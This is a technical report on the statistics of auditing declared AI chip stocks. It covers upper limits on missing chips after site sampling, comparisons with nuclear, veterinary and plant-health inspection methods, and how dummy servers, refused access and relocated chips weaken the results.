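| Normal interval | The estimate follows a bell curve and its standard error is accurate; two-stage draws allowed | 190 and 4,600 | Upper limit too low when the draw misses the worst sites |
| Korn-Graubard | Clustered checks behave like a smaller number of independent ones; two-stage draws allowed | 690 and 6,000, or 630 and 6,300 with the degrees-of-freedom correction | Overstates the effective sample size when the draw misses the worst sites |
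| Stringer | Independent, size-proportional visits; two-stage draws allowed on that condition | Upper limit of 87,000 outside the campuses, for the 20 size-proportional visits | Treats every undetected error as total |
| Multinomial | As for Stringer, with the shares sorted into classes | At least 83,000 outside the campuses, for the same visits | Harder to compute, with little gain from 20 visits |
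| Hoeffding, by stratum | Shares between 0 and 1 and random draws; two-stage draws allowed | Upper limit of 176,000 | Ignores how little the visited sites vary |
| Betting | As for Hoeffding, with bets set before each draw; versions that adjust for draws without replacement need full counts at each site | Upper limit outside the campuses of 85,000 for size-proportional visits, or 106,000 for the actual plan | Still very wide with 20 visits, and bold bets fail if one site is empty |

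## What a sample with no missing chips rules out

Suppose the inspectors in the invented country make the same 24 visits and find all 4,500 sampled chips. The usual formulas then estimate that no chips are missing, with a standard error of zero, although nobody has checked the other 995,500 chips on the list. The reasoning behind the exact binomial limits gives a usable upper limit, which is the largest number of missing chips that would still produce a sample with none missing at least 5 percent of the time.

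For a single site, or a simple random sample from one list, the chance of finding no missing chips in the sample depends only on how many are missing. In a two-stage sample it also depends on where they are missing from, which can raise the upper limit on the number missing more than a hundredfold. The figures below assume that inspectors notice whenever a chip they look for is missing.

### The limit for one site

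A site lists N chips, U of them are missing, and inspectors check n at random. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n chips from N, and C(N − U, n) of those choices contain no missing chip. The chance of a clean sample is therefore

P(clean) = C(N − U, n) / C(N, n)

This is the hypergeometric probability of drawing no missing chips. Written out, it is a product of n factors:

(N − U)/N × (N − U − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − U − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

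The first factor is the chance that the first chip is present, the second is the chance that the next one is too, and so on. To find the limit, inspectors set the product equal to 0.05 and solve for U.

A computer can do this by trial and error. In 1982 inspectors had pocket calculators, so the IAEA manual offers an approximation, Method 5.6. It replaces all n factors with the middle one, which is 1 − 2U/(2N − n + 1), and the product becomes a simple power. Writing β for the 5 percent and solving for U gives

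U = 0.5 × (1 − β^(1/n)) × (2N − n + 1)

In the manual's example, inspectors at a nuclear fuel factory check 48 of 360 items of mixed-oxide powder and find no defects. The formula gives an upper limit of 20.4 defects, which the manual rounds up to 21. The exact probability of finding no defects is 5.3 percent if 20 items are defective and 4.5 percent if 21 are, so at a 5 percent threshold the limit is strictly 20, not 21.

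An even simpler version is the rule of three. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so when the sample is a small part of the list, 1 − β^(1/n) is close to 3/n and the limit is close to

U ≈ 3 × N/n

That is three times the weight of a sampled chip. In the powder example it gives 22.5. This is slightly too high because the rule ignores the fact that the inspectors have already checked 13 percent of the items. For the sites in the invented country, it is nearly as good as the longer formula:

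| Clean visit to | Chips checked | Rule of three | IAEA formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campus | 500 of 100,000 | 600 | 596 |
| A mid-sized site | 200 of 10,000 | 150 | 147 |
| A small site | 50 of 1,000 | 60 | 57 |

The campus has the highest limit in chips but the lowest as a share of the site, 0.6 percent compared with almost 6 percent at the small site. The size of the list hardly matters except by changing the fraction checked. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) applies the same formula to audits of confidential records. In its example, auditors who check each item with a probability of 10 percent select at least one of fifty bad items more than 99 percent of the time, but a single bad item only 10 percent of the time. Inspectors would have to check more than 95 percent of the list to rule out even one missing chip at 95 percent confidence.

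If inspectors do find defects in a simple random sample, the IAEA's Method 5.7 gives an upper limit on the number of defects, using a normal approximation to the hypergeometric distribution. With two defects among the 48 items checked, the limit is 44 defects in all, or 42 among the 312 unchecked items. The exact distribution again gives a limit one lower, 43 in all. Each item checked represents 7.5 items on the list, so the two defects raise the estimate from 0 to 15. They raise the upper limit by 23, so the uncertainty grows along with the estimate.

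### Published figures for random chip checks

Several proposals for tracking AI chips use this kind of arithmetic. In *How to Enforce The Chip Ban*, Schneider, Fist and Heim (2023) suggested that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, check a small random share of all controlled chips sold. They estimated that 5,000 checks a year would give over 90 percent confidence that nobody was smuggling chips on the scale of a supercomputer, which they put at thousands of chips.

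The arithmetic appears in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a US think tank's working paper that Fist wrote with Erich Grunewald. If M of the S chips in the world's stock are missing, a randomly chosen chip is present with probability 1 − M/S, and n independent checks all come out clean with probability (1 − M/S)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − p, where p is the required chance of finding at least one missing chip, gives

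n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/S)

For 10,000 missing chips out of 1 million and p = 0.9, the formula gives 229 checks. CNAS wants 90% confidence for every six-month period, which takes about 460 checks a year. With a stock of 10 million, 10,000 missing chips are only 0.1% of the total, and the formula gives about 2,300 checks per half-year, or 4,600 a year. CNAS rounds this up to checking one chip in 2,000 each year, or 5,000 chips.

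The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on how many chips count as large-scale smuggling, and "thousands of chips" could mean most numbers between 1,000 and 10,000. When inspectors check 2,500 chips in half a year from a stock of 10 million, they have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip if 10,000 are missing. The chance is 71 percent if 5,000 are missing and 22 percent if 1,000 are.

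Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, derives a similar formula for a different purpose. The inspectors there want to find out whether anyone has used a large number of chips to train an AI model in breaks of agreed rules. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the model it is working on, and inspectors who find one such snapshot can trace the whole training run. The number of chips to check in each monitoring period is

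s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ))) × Tₘ/T

H is the number of operations in the training run, a is the number one chip performs in a day, and T is the length of the run in days, so the run needs H/(aT) chips. Dividing by C, the number of chips in the stock, gives the share of the stock that the run needs. The next factor is the chance that a chip has saved at least one snapshot during a monitoring period of Tₘ days, if it saves an average of f snapshots a day. The last factor spreads the checks over the monitoring periods that the run lasts. The formula would be the same as CNAS's if every chip in the run had a snapshot and the run lasted one period.

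One of Shavit's examples is close to the supercomputer case. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 4,030 H100s for a year, or 0.04 percent of a stock of 10 million chips. With one snapshot every ten days and monthly inspections, 95 percent of the run's chips would have a snapshot to find, and inspectors would need about 6,020 checks a year for a 90 percent chance of catching the run. Smaller runs take far more checks. For a run of about 10²⁵ operations on chips three times as fast, Shavit calculates 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

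Both formulas treat each check as an independent draw from the whole stock, which Shavit's derivation compares to tossing a weighted coin. This is accurate if the inspectorate picks serial numbers at random and then looks for those particular chips, wherever they are. CNAS proposed doing that by having owners mail the chips in. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) keeps the idea and proposes giving the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, which is too little time to bring it back from a forbidden country. Because owners send the chips in, the inspectorate doesn't need to choose sites first.

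The formulas do not apply when inspectors choose sites first. Suppose that 10,000 chips are missing in the invented country. Under CNAS's formula, 4,500 checks are practically certain to include a missing chip, since the chance that they include none is 0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰, less than one in a billion billion. But if all 10,000 are missing from one mid-sized site, the inspectors have a 75 percent chance of not visiting it, and then they will find every chip they check in its place.

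Some later proposals don't specify whether inspectors would sample individual chips or data centers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits of a chip register would probably be enough to catch diversion, because a data center that can train a frontier model needs so many chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips to rule out large undeclared clusters. Both arguments work well if inspectors draw chips one at a time. If they visit a random selection of data centers instead, the number of chips a diverter needs helps much less, because the diverter could take them all from one data center.

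### The limit for the 24 visits

The easiest way to get a limit for the clean two-stage sample is to treat it as 4,500 chips drawn from the national list. The IAEA formula then gives

0.5 × (1 − 0.05^(1/4,500)) × (2,000,000 − 4,500 + 1) = 664

or about 660 missing chips. This is wrong for two reasons. Chips at small sites had only half the chance of selection that other chips had, and the inspectors did not draw the chips independently.

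The first problem can be fixed by setting the limit at three times the largest weight, or 1,200 chips. Every listed chip had at least a 1 in 400 chance of entering the sample, so if U chips are missing, the sample would contain at least U/400 of them on average. If the missing chips are spread thinly over many sites, the chance that the sample contains none of them is at most about e^(−U/400), which falls to 5 percent when U is 1,200. The same correction would apply to CNAS's program if it checked trusted cloud companies less often, as CNAS suggests, because the limit would then depend on the chips with the smallest chance of selection.

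The second problem is far more serious. The figure of 1,200 still assumes that the missing chips are scattered, for instance six at each of the 200 small sites. A diverter who empties whole sites leaves many more chips missing without making a clean sample any less likely. Suppose that nine of the 40 mid-sized sites are completely empty. The inspectors visit ten of the 40, and the chance that all ten are among the 31 full ones is

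C(31, 10) / C(40, 10) = 0.052

So in 5.2 percent of draws, the inspectors would find every chip they looked for while 90,000 chips were missing. With ten empty sites, the chance falls to 3.5 percent, which is low enough to rule out. A limit that holds wherever the chips are missing from is therefore about 90,000, or 9 percent of the national list. (The exact maximum is a few dozen higher, because the chance is still slightly above 5 percent.)

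By the same calculation, 50 of the 200 small sites could be empty, which would mean only 50,000 missing chips. The chance that ten random visits avoid all 50 is C(150, 10)/C(200, 10), which is also 5.2 percent. The inspectors visit every campus, so a sample with no missing chips rules out total losses there of more than about 600 chips.

The number of chips inspectors check at each site has almost no effect on the 90,000. Even if they looked for all 510,000 chips at the 24 sites they visited and found every one, nine unvisited mid-sized sites could still be empty.

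### Combining the strata

Adding the limits for the three strata gives 90,000 + 50,000 + 600, or about 140,600 missing chips. This sum is a safe limit after a clean sample, but it is much higher than it needs to be, because a sample is clean only if all three strata come out clean. If nine mid-sized and 50 small sites were empty, the chance of a clean sample would be 0.052 × 0.052, or about 0.3 percent, even with nothing missing at the campuses. The inspectors can therefore rule out this combination with far more than 95 percent confidence.

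To find the right limit, inspectors have to find the combination of losses with the largest total that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a clean sample. Emptying a mid-sized site removes 10,000 chips and lowers that chance by 25 percent for the first site and 31 percent for the ninth. Removing 10,000 chips from small sites requires emptying ten of them, which lowers the chance by 41 percent. The worst combination therefore has essentially all the losses at mid-sized sites. Emptying eight mid-sized and eight small sites, for example, would also leave a 5 percent chance of a clean sample, but would remove only 88,000 chips.

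Under this plan, the national limit is about the same as the largest limit for any one stratum, but this is a coincidence. Suppose the inspectors had instead used 13 of their 20 visits outside the campuses for mid-sized sites and seven for small ones. The limit would be 60,000 chips for the mid-sized sites alone and 68,000 for the small sites alone. The worst combination would be four empty mid-sized sites and 34 empty small ones, which would mean 74,000 missing chips and a 5.1 percent chance of a clean sample. That total is more than either limit alone but far less than their sum of 128,000.

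This other split would also have worked better against someone who empties sites, with a limit of 74,000 instead of 90,000. The improvement is small because 20 visits are too few for 240 sites, however the inspectors divide them.

### Why the limit was lower when ten chips were missing

When the inspectors found ten missing chips, Korn and Graubard's method gave an upper limit of about 6,000. The limit is higher, at 90,000, when they find none, because the two calculations make different assumptions about unvisited sites.

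Korn and Graubard's method relies on the spread between visited sites. In the earlier sample, even the worst-hit site was missing only an estimated 4 percent of its chips, so the method gives little weight to the possibility that some unvisited sites are empty. The limit of 90,000 allows for it fully. To compare the two samples fairly, one has to make the same assumption for both:

| Result of the 24 visits | If unvisited sites resemble visited ones | If unvisited sites may be empty |
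|---|---|---|
| Ten missing chips | About 6,000 | About 106,000 outside the campuses |
| No missing chips | About 2,250 | About 90,000 |

The 106,000 is the betting limit for the actual plan. The 2,250 is only a rough figure, because a clean sample has no variation from which to calculate an effective sample size. The calculation instead applies the rule of three to the 1,330 independent checks from the earlier sample. In both columns, the limit is lower for the clean sample, as it should be.

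Many assumptions are possible between these two. Plant-health inspectors face a similar choice when they check shipments for pests. NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling*, a manual for plant protection agencies, covers simple random samples and clustered pests in separate sections, and it uses the beta-binomial distribution for clustered pests. In that model, the share of infested items varies from place to place, and a correlation ρ measures how much. At ρ = 0 every place has the same expected share, and at ρ = 1 each place is either completely infested or completely clean.

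Applied to the mid-sized sites alone, the beta-binomial model gives these limits for ten clean visits with 200 checks each:

- about 600 missing chips if ρ is 0
- about 4,200 if ρ is 0.1
- about 20,000 if ρ is 0.5

The inspectors would need to know ρ to choose among these, but they can't estimate it from a sample with no missing chips. They could use a value from earlier inspections that did find missing chips, but those chips might have been missing because of repairs and clerical errors, which probably cluster much less than theft. An operator who wanted a low limit would argue for a low ρ, and the inspectors couldn't use the sample to check that value.

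### What would bring the limit down

If the inspectors visited 20 mid-sized and 20 small sites instead of ten of each, a clean sample would rule out five or more empty mid-sized sites, and the limit would fall from 90,000 to 40,000. Lowering the limit further would take many more visits. To rule out even one empty mid-sized site at 95 percent confidence, they would have to visit 39 of the 40, because with 38 visits they would still have exactly a 5 percent chance of missing it.

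*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a search for undeclared chips, but samples sites instead of chips. It calculates how many random visits to large electricity users would find at least one hidden cluster within two years with 95 percent probability, assuming that a visit always reveals a cluster if there is one. If a training run of 10²⁶ operations is split among 131 clusters of 16 chips, with about 235,000 places to hide them, inspectors need 2,649 visits a year, which cover about 2 percent of the candidates over two years. If the same run uses a single cluster of 2,048 chips, they need only 329 visits a year, because few sites use enough electricity to hide it. But those 658 visits over two years have to cover 95 percent of the candidates, which implies that there are about 690. Random visits are therefore a weak tool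 against a violation at a single site unless the list of candidates is short.

Requests for individual chips avoid the problem. If the inspectorate drew 4,500 serial numbers from the national list and owners sent in every chip on time, the limit of about 660 would be correct even if a diverter had tried to empty whole sites. The burden on data centers might be tolerable. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of hardware and memory failures. A sample of 4,500 from a million chips is also 0.45 percent, so sampling once a year would roughly double the number of chips technicians have to remove. Sampling at CNAS's rate of one chip in 2,000 would increase that number by only a ninth. Collecting the 4,500 chips would still be a large logistical undertaking, because they would come from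 almost every site in the country.

The other way to lower the limit is to show that no site can have lost more than a certain share of its chips. Suppose independent evidence rules out losses above 10 percent at any site, so a mid-sized site can be missing at most 1,000 chips. If inspectors visit a site missing that many and check 200 chips, the chance of finding all 200 in place is below one in a billion. The limit therefore still depends on how many affected sites the draw could miss, which is nine, but each accounts for 1,000 missing chips instead of 10,000, so the limit falls to about 9,000.

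| Largest possible loss at any site | Worst pattern of losses | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | Nine mid-sized sites missing 10,000 chips each | 90,000 |
| 50 percent | Nine mid-sized sites missing 5,000 each | 45,000 |
| 10 percent | Nine mid-sized sites missing 1,000 each | 9,000 |
| 5 percent | Nine mid-sized sites missing 500 each | 4,500 |
| 1 percent | About 128 small sites missing 10 each | 1,300 |

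The pattern changes when the cap is 1 percent, because inspectors who check 50 chips at a small site missing ten have only a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. Lowering the cap further barely changes the limit, which approaches the 1,200 for scattered losses.

A cap like this has to come from evidence about all the sites, especially the 220 that inspectors did not visit, and electricity use is one possible source. By Parshall's figures, an H100 in a working server draws about 1 kilowatt, or 1.6 with cooling, so a mid-sized site would use around 16 megawatts. An empty site would be obvious from its meter readings unless the operator ran other equipment to use the power. Losing 10 percent of the chips would lower the load by only 1.6 megawatts, as could leaving servers idle. Electricity records therefore seem more likely to support a cap of 50 percent than one of 10 percent,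 and a 50 percent cap leaves the limit at 45,000.

Avellar and Grunewald describe two methods that could cover more sites than inspectors can visit. In a video walkthrough, staff carry a camera through the building and follow an inspector's unpredictable instructions. This could show that the racks at an unvisited site are not empty, though an operator could fake a remote inspection more easily than a physical one. The second method measures how quickly a chip responds to messages from servers at known locations, which puts an upper bound on its distance from them. In principle, this method could cover every chip that is switched on and connected, which could support a cap much lower than 10 percent. Developers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own version. But an operator could use faster connections to make distant chips seem closer, and chips in storage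 would not respond.

The inspectors should report the cap along with the limit, because the limit is proportional to the cap. If they announce a limit of 9,000 missing chips using a cap of 10 percent, but the true maximum loss at a site was 30 percent, the correct limit was 27,000.

### Minimum losses in animal-disease surveys

Veterinary authorities have long had to show that a country is free of a disease without testing every animal. Their surveys also use two-stage samples, with herds in place of sites and animals in place of chips. In the approach of Cameron and Baldock (1998), planners assume in advance that the disease, if present, affects at least a certain share of herds and at least a certain share of the animals in each affected herd. A survey that finds no cases then shows, with a stated confidence, that the disease is not present at or above those levels.

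The calculation first uses the minimum share of infected animals within an affected herd to work out the chance that inspectors who visit such a herd find at least one infected animal. It then uses the minimum share of affected herds to work out how likely the survey is to include one. For chip inspections, the equivalent of the first result is the site-level sensitivity, the chance that inspectors who visit a site with many missing chips notice that something is wrong.

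Suppose the inspectors in the invented country assume that any serious diversion affects at least 30 percent of the small sites and at least 5 percent of the chips at each affected site. An affected site would then be missing at least 50 of its 1,000 chips, and inspectors who check 50 would find at least one missing 93 percent of the time. Each visit to a small site would have at least a 0.30 × 0.93 = 0.28 chance of turning up a discrepancy, so the probability that ten visits are all clean would be at most about 0.72¹⁰, or less than 4 percent. If all ten visits were clean, the inspectors could report with 96 percent confidence that there was no diversion at that level.

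Minimums like these are justified for a contagious disease because an infection that has been in a country for some time tends to spread within and between herds. Missing chips don't spread this way, and a diverter who knows the minimums can take everything from a few sites and stay below the 30 percent. If 10 percent of the small sites (20 of them) are empty, then 20,000 chips are missing, but the inspectors still have a 34 percent chance of a clean sample. Their 96 percent confidence applies only if chips are missing in the pattern they assumed.

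The minimums are easier to defend when chips are missing for innocent reasons. Repairs, mislaid equipment and careless record-keeping probably occur at many sites, and earlier inspections could show how common they are. An inspectorate that only wants to know whether the declared list is well kept could reasonably set minimums on that basis.

Against someone who chooses where to take chips from, it makes more sense to start from the amount that would matter. Nuclear inspectors do this. As Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann describe in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, they begin with a goal quantity of nuclear material and work out m, the number of defective items it would take to add up to that quantity. The sample size n then follows from

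1 − n/N = β^(1/m)

where N is the number of items and β is the acceptable chance of missing all the defects. The goal quantity reflects what someone could do with the material, so it does not depend on a guess about the diverter's habits.

For chips, the items would be sites, and the goal might be 10,000 chips, which CNAS uses as the size of a large training cluster. One mid-sized site is enough to reach that goal, so m is 1, and with β = 0.05 the formula requires visits to 38 of the 40 mid-sized sites. It takes ten small sites to reach it, so m is 10, and the formula requires visits to 52 of the 200. With the four campuses, that makes 94 visits, almost four times as many as the inspectors can manage. The number is so high because of what the inspectors want to rule out. If they only wanted to rule out chips missing from at least 30 percent of sites, they could do so with the same 95 percent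 confidence in ten visits.

A lower chance of detection may still be enough to deter a diverter. Parshall quotes a condition from Avenhaus and Canty, who wrote a 1996 book on verification, under which a rational actor breaks the rules only if

P(caught) < gain / (gain + penalty)

Under the original plan, an operator who empties one mid-sized site has a 25 percent chance of receiving a visit. By this condition, taking the site's 10,000 chips is worthwhile if the gain is more than a third of the penalty. The 95 percent confidence in the limit of 90,000 does not apply to this operator, because it is the chance of catching someone who empties ten sites or more.

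## Deceived inspectors, refused access and chips outside the declared list

Every estimate and limit so far assumes that inspectors can tell whether a sampled chip is present, that they can enter every sampled site, and that the declared list covers every chip in the country. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the result has an error that a larger sample does not reduce. The standard error does not include this error, because it measures only the variation from random sampling.

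### Misread chips

Dummy servers and mistyped serial numbers can both lead inspectors to misread a chip. Let r be the share of missing chips that they recognize as missing, and f the share of present chips that they wrongly flag. If a share p of the listed chips is missing, the share that inspectors flag will average

q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

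In the invented country, the weighted share of discrepancies is q = 0.0024. Suppose that inspectors recognize 90 percent of missing chips and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of present ones. Then

p = (0.0024 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.00156

or about 1,560 missing chips instead of 2,400. False alarms account for about 1,000 of the original 2,400. The other 1,400 are the 90 percent of missing chips that inspectors recognized.

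A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand has a large effect because missing chips are rare. For each missing chip, there are about 640 present ones that inspectors could misread as missing. The table keeps r at 90 percent and varies only f.

| Present chips wrongly flagged | Corrected estimate of missing chips |
|---|---|
| None | 2,670 |
| 0.05 percent | 2,110 |
| 0.1 percent | 1,560 |
| 0.2 percent | 450 |
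| 0.3 percent | −670 |

The other error matters much less. If inspectors recognized only 80 percent of missing chips, the corrected estimate would rise from 1,560 to 1,750.

A negative estimate means the assumed false-alarm rate would produce more discrepancies than the inspectors found. If the national estimate is negative, they might reasonably report it as zero, but they shouldn't do this for individual strata. The corrected estimate for the campuses is about −220, and replacing it with zero would raise the national estimate from 1,560 to 1,780.

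The correction also divides the standard error by the same 0.899, raising it from 1,340 to about 1,490. That is nearly as large as the corrected estimate, and it assumes the inspectors know both error rates exactly. If they instead measured the false-alarm rate in a trial with 5,000 chips that were certainly present, and misread five, the 95 percent interval for the rate would run from about 0.03 to 0.23 percent. Over that range, the corrected estimate falls from about 2,300 to under 100, before allowing for sampling error.

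Rechecking each discrepancy is usually better than relying on the formula, because there are only ten and a recheck shows which were false alarms, while the formula gives only an average. Which ones were false matters because discrepancies at different sites have different weights. If the two at the small site turn out to be typing errors, the estimate falls from 2,400 to 1,600. If the two false alarms were at mid-sized site A, it falls only to 2,000. Either figure still has to be divided by 0.9, because rechecking the flagged chips can't find fakes among the roughly 4,490 chips that inspectors accepted.

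False alarms also make a clean sample unlikely. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, inspectors who check 4,500 chips have only about a 1 percent chance of flagging none, even if nothing is missing. In practice, then, a clean sample is one in which inspectors have resolved every discrepancy. Missed fakes raise the limit for thinly scattered losses from 1,200 to about 1,330. If inspectors misread each chip independently, missed fakes hardly affect the limit of 90,000 for empty sites, because inspectors would have to accept 200 fakes in a row to miss an empty mid-sized site.

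### The Super Micro inspections

Inspectors could well accept 200 fakes in a row if an operator has filled the building with them. US prosecutors allege a similar deception in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. They allege that three people linked to Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds AI servers, diverted servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia, and staged thousands of "dummy" servers, nonworking physical replicas, where the buyer was supposedly storing the real ones.

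Super Micro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real equipment had already gone to China. If all of them were dummies and each real server held eight chips, a common number, the count overstated the chips present by almost 17,000.

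Prosecutors say that some of the same dummies were on display again in December 2025, when the US Commerce Department came to inspect. Before that visit, one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker allegedly removed serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and put them on the dummies and their boxes.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to defraud the United States (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw pleaded not guilty in April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court, and Super Micro is not a defendant (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Sun's plea does not establish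 how many of the 2,107 servers were dummies.

If the allegations are right, a random sample of serial numbers would have worked no better than the count. Inspectors who compared stickers with the list would have recorded every sampled chip as present, and checking 2,000 chips instead of 200 would only have produced more false matches. Switching on some of the servers and reading the serial numbers electronically would have worked better, since a nonworking replica can't respond. But that is slow for boxed equipment, and a warehouse may not have enough power or cooling.

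Better equipment would not help if the inspectors were compromised. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarizes allegations that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with the buyer's executives to manage access during audits. Managing access also undermines the random draw.

### How deception changes the clean-sample limit

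Site-level sensitivity is the chance that a visit to a badly affected site reveals a problem. It depends partly on the sample, since inspectors might happen to pick only chips that are present. At an empty site every chip is missing, so the sensitivity, s, depends only on whether the operator can fool the inspectors.

The limit of 90,000 after a clean sample assumes that s is 1. If s is lower, an empty site can go unnoticed even when inspectors visit it. This matters most for the campuses. Inspectors always visit them, so an empty campus has a 1 − s chance of going unnoticed, compared with no chance when s is 1.

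With s = 0.9, the worst case that a clean sample does not rule out works out as follows:

1. One empty campus passes its visit 10 percent of the time. That is already 100,000 missing chips.
2. Two empty mid-sized sites both escape notice about 60 percent of the time, mostly because the draw doesn't include them. Together with the campus, this leaves a 6.0 percent chance of a clean sample.
3. A third mid-sized site would bring the chance down to 4.6 percent, which is too low. Three small sites bring it down to 5.2 percent.

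The limit is therefore 123,000, or about 120,000. The table repeats the calculation for other sensitivities, assuming that each deception succeeds or fails independently.

| Site-level sensitivity | Worst pattern of empty sites | Upper limit on missing chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nine mid-sized | 90,000 |
| 0.95 | One campus | 100,000 |
| 0.9 | One campus, two mid-sized, three small | 123,000 |
| 0.8 | One campus, five mid-sized, five small | 155,000 |
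| 0.7 | Two campuses, three mid-sized | 230,000 |
| 0.5 | Four campuses, one mid-sized, three small | 413,000 |

At a sensitivity of 0.5, all four campuses could be empty and still pass their visits 6 percent of the time. If inspectors visited all 244 sites, the limit would fall only from 413,000 to about 400,000. At a sensitivity of 0.9, it would fall from 123,000 to about 100,000.

Repeat visits to the campuses would help if each gave an independent chance of noticing the deception. Two such visits, each with a sensitivity of 0.5, have a combined sensitivity of 0.75. But an operator who fooled the first team may well fool the second in the same way, and the alleged reuse in December of dummies from August suggests this is a realistic concern. The second team should use a different method, for instance switching servers on if the first team read labels.

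The table also becomes too optimistic if one operator runs many sites and uses the same trick at all of them. Suppose the trick has a 10 percent chance of working everywhere and otherwise works nowhere. Then even if every chip in the country were missing, the sample would still be clean 10 percent of the time, so no number of visits could support a limit at 95 percent confidence.

Nobody has published a measured sensitivity for chip inspections. The Super Micro case can't supply one, because it is a single case and it came to light (surveillance cameras recorded the alleged work with the stickers). An inspectorate could run its own trials, in which one team stages dummies and another inspects without knowing where they are, but it would need more than a few. If the inspectors noticed the deception in all of 20 trials, they could claim a sensitivity of at least 0.86 with 95 percent confidence.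 To claim 0.95, they would need 59 trials without a failure. Even then, the trials would be weak evidence of how often inspectors would catch an operator who fakes servers better than the inspectorate's own team does.

When inspectors find missing chips, the simplest correction for deception is to divide the estimate by s. An estimate of 2,400 becomes about 2,670 if s is 0.9 and 4,800 if s is 0.5. The correction is right on average if deception is equally likely to succeed at every site with missing chips, but operators with more to hide have more reason to stage dummies. If mid-sized site A had fooled the inspectors this way, they would have estimated 1,200, and dividing by 0.9 would have raised that only to about 1,330.

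### Refused access

Suppose that site A doesn't stage anything and simply refuses to let the inspectors in. They have results from 23 sites and must decide what to do about the 24th. There are three common choices:

- **Drop the site.** The inspectors leave it out of the sum, which amounts to assuming that nothing is missing there. The estimate is 200 + 200 + 800 = 1,200.
- **Reweight the others.** The nine mid-sized sites that let inspectors in stand for all 40, so their weight rises from 4 to 40/9. Site B's 50 missing chips now count as 222, and the estimate is about 1,220. Sending the inspectors to a substitute site relies on the same assumption, that the site that refused is like the others.
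- **Count every unseen chip as missing.** Site A contributes 10,000 × 4 = 40,000, and the estimate is 41,200.

The choice also affects the limit. Suppose the inspectors find every chip they look for at the other 23 sites.

| Treatment of the refusal | Estimate, with the earlier discrepancies elsewhere | Upper limit, with no discrepancies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the site | 1,200 | 90,000 |
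| Reweight the others | 1,220 | 100,000 |
| Count unseen chips as missing | 41,200 | About 140,000 |

The last limit allows for operators refusing entry whenever inspectors draw an empty site. If 14 mid-sized sites are empty, a draw of ten includes at most one of them 5.8 percent of the time, so one refusal and nine clean visits do not rule out 14 empty sites.

Reweighting is standard in household surveys, where people who don't answer the door are usually busy or uninterested. It is hard to justify here, because an operator with an empty site has a strong reason to refuse. An empty site adds 40,000 missing chips to the national estimate if inspectors get in, but nothing if the operator refuses and the inspectors reweight. The estimate for the whole stratum is then a few hundred chips. Counting every unseen chip as missing removes the advantage of refusing, since an empty site adds 40,000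 either way.

When refusal may be deliberate, only the third choice is defensible for an upper limit. It is less suitable as a best estimate, because 41,200 has a standard error of about 34,600 and is an unbiased estimate of the number of chips that are either missing or at sites that would refuse a visit. Some of those chips are probably in their racks. Together, 1,200 and 41,200 give a range for the estimate that requires no guess about the operator's motives.

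This rule is hard on honest operators who can't admit inspectors because of a flood or a power failure. Rescheduling the visit seems fairer to them, but it also gives dishonest operators time to prepare. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the stickers were moved on December 18, 2025, the day before the Commerce inspection, according to EconoTimes. Because a single evening might be enough, inspectors should accept a late visit only if somebody has watched the entrances in the meantime. They also need to announce the rule before the draw, so that nobody can accuse them of choosing it to suit the result.

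Inspectors can apply the same rule to part of a site. If 20 of the 200 chips they draw at a mid-sized site are in a locked hall, and each drawn chip represents 200, those 20 add 20 × 200 = 4,000 to the worst-case estimate. A refusal at a campus isn't scaled up, because each campus represents only itself, but it still adds 100,000 to the limit of 90,000 from an otherwise clean sample.

### Chips that move during the inspection

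An operator can use the time between the 24 visits to show inspectors the same chips twice. Suppose two mid-sized sites each list 10,000 chips but hold only 10,000 in total. If inspectors visit the second site two weeks after the first, the operator can truck the chips there and change their labels in the meantime. Both sites then look complete, and the 10,000 missing chips add nothing to the estimate.

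In principle, an operator who knew the order of the visits could fill all 24 sites in turn from a single stock of 100,000 chips. Inspectors would then find no chips missing from their sample, even if the other 900,000 were gone. Moving 100,000 chips unnoticed would be very difficult, but moving chips between small sites would be much easier, because 1,000 chips fill only 125 eight-chip servers. Inspectors can make such moves harder by visiting the largest sites on the same day and naming each of the other sites only when they arrive.

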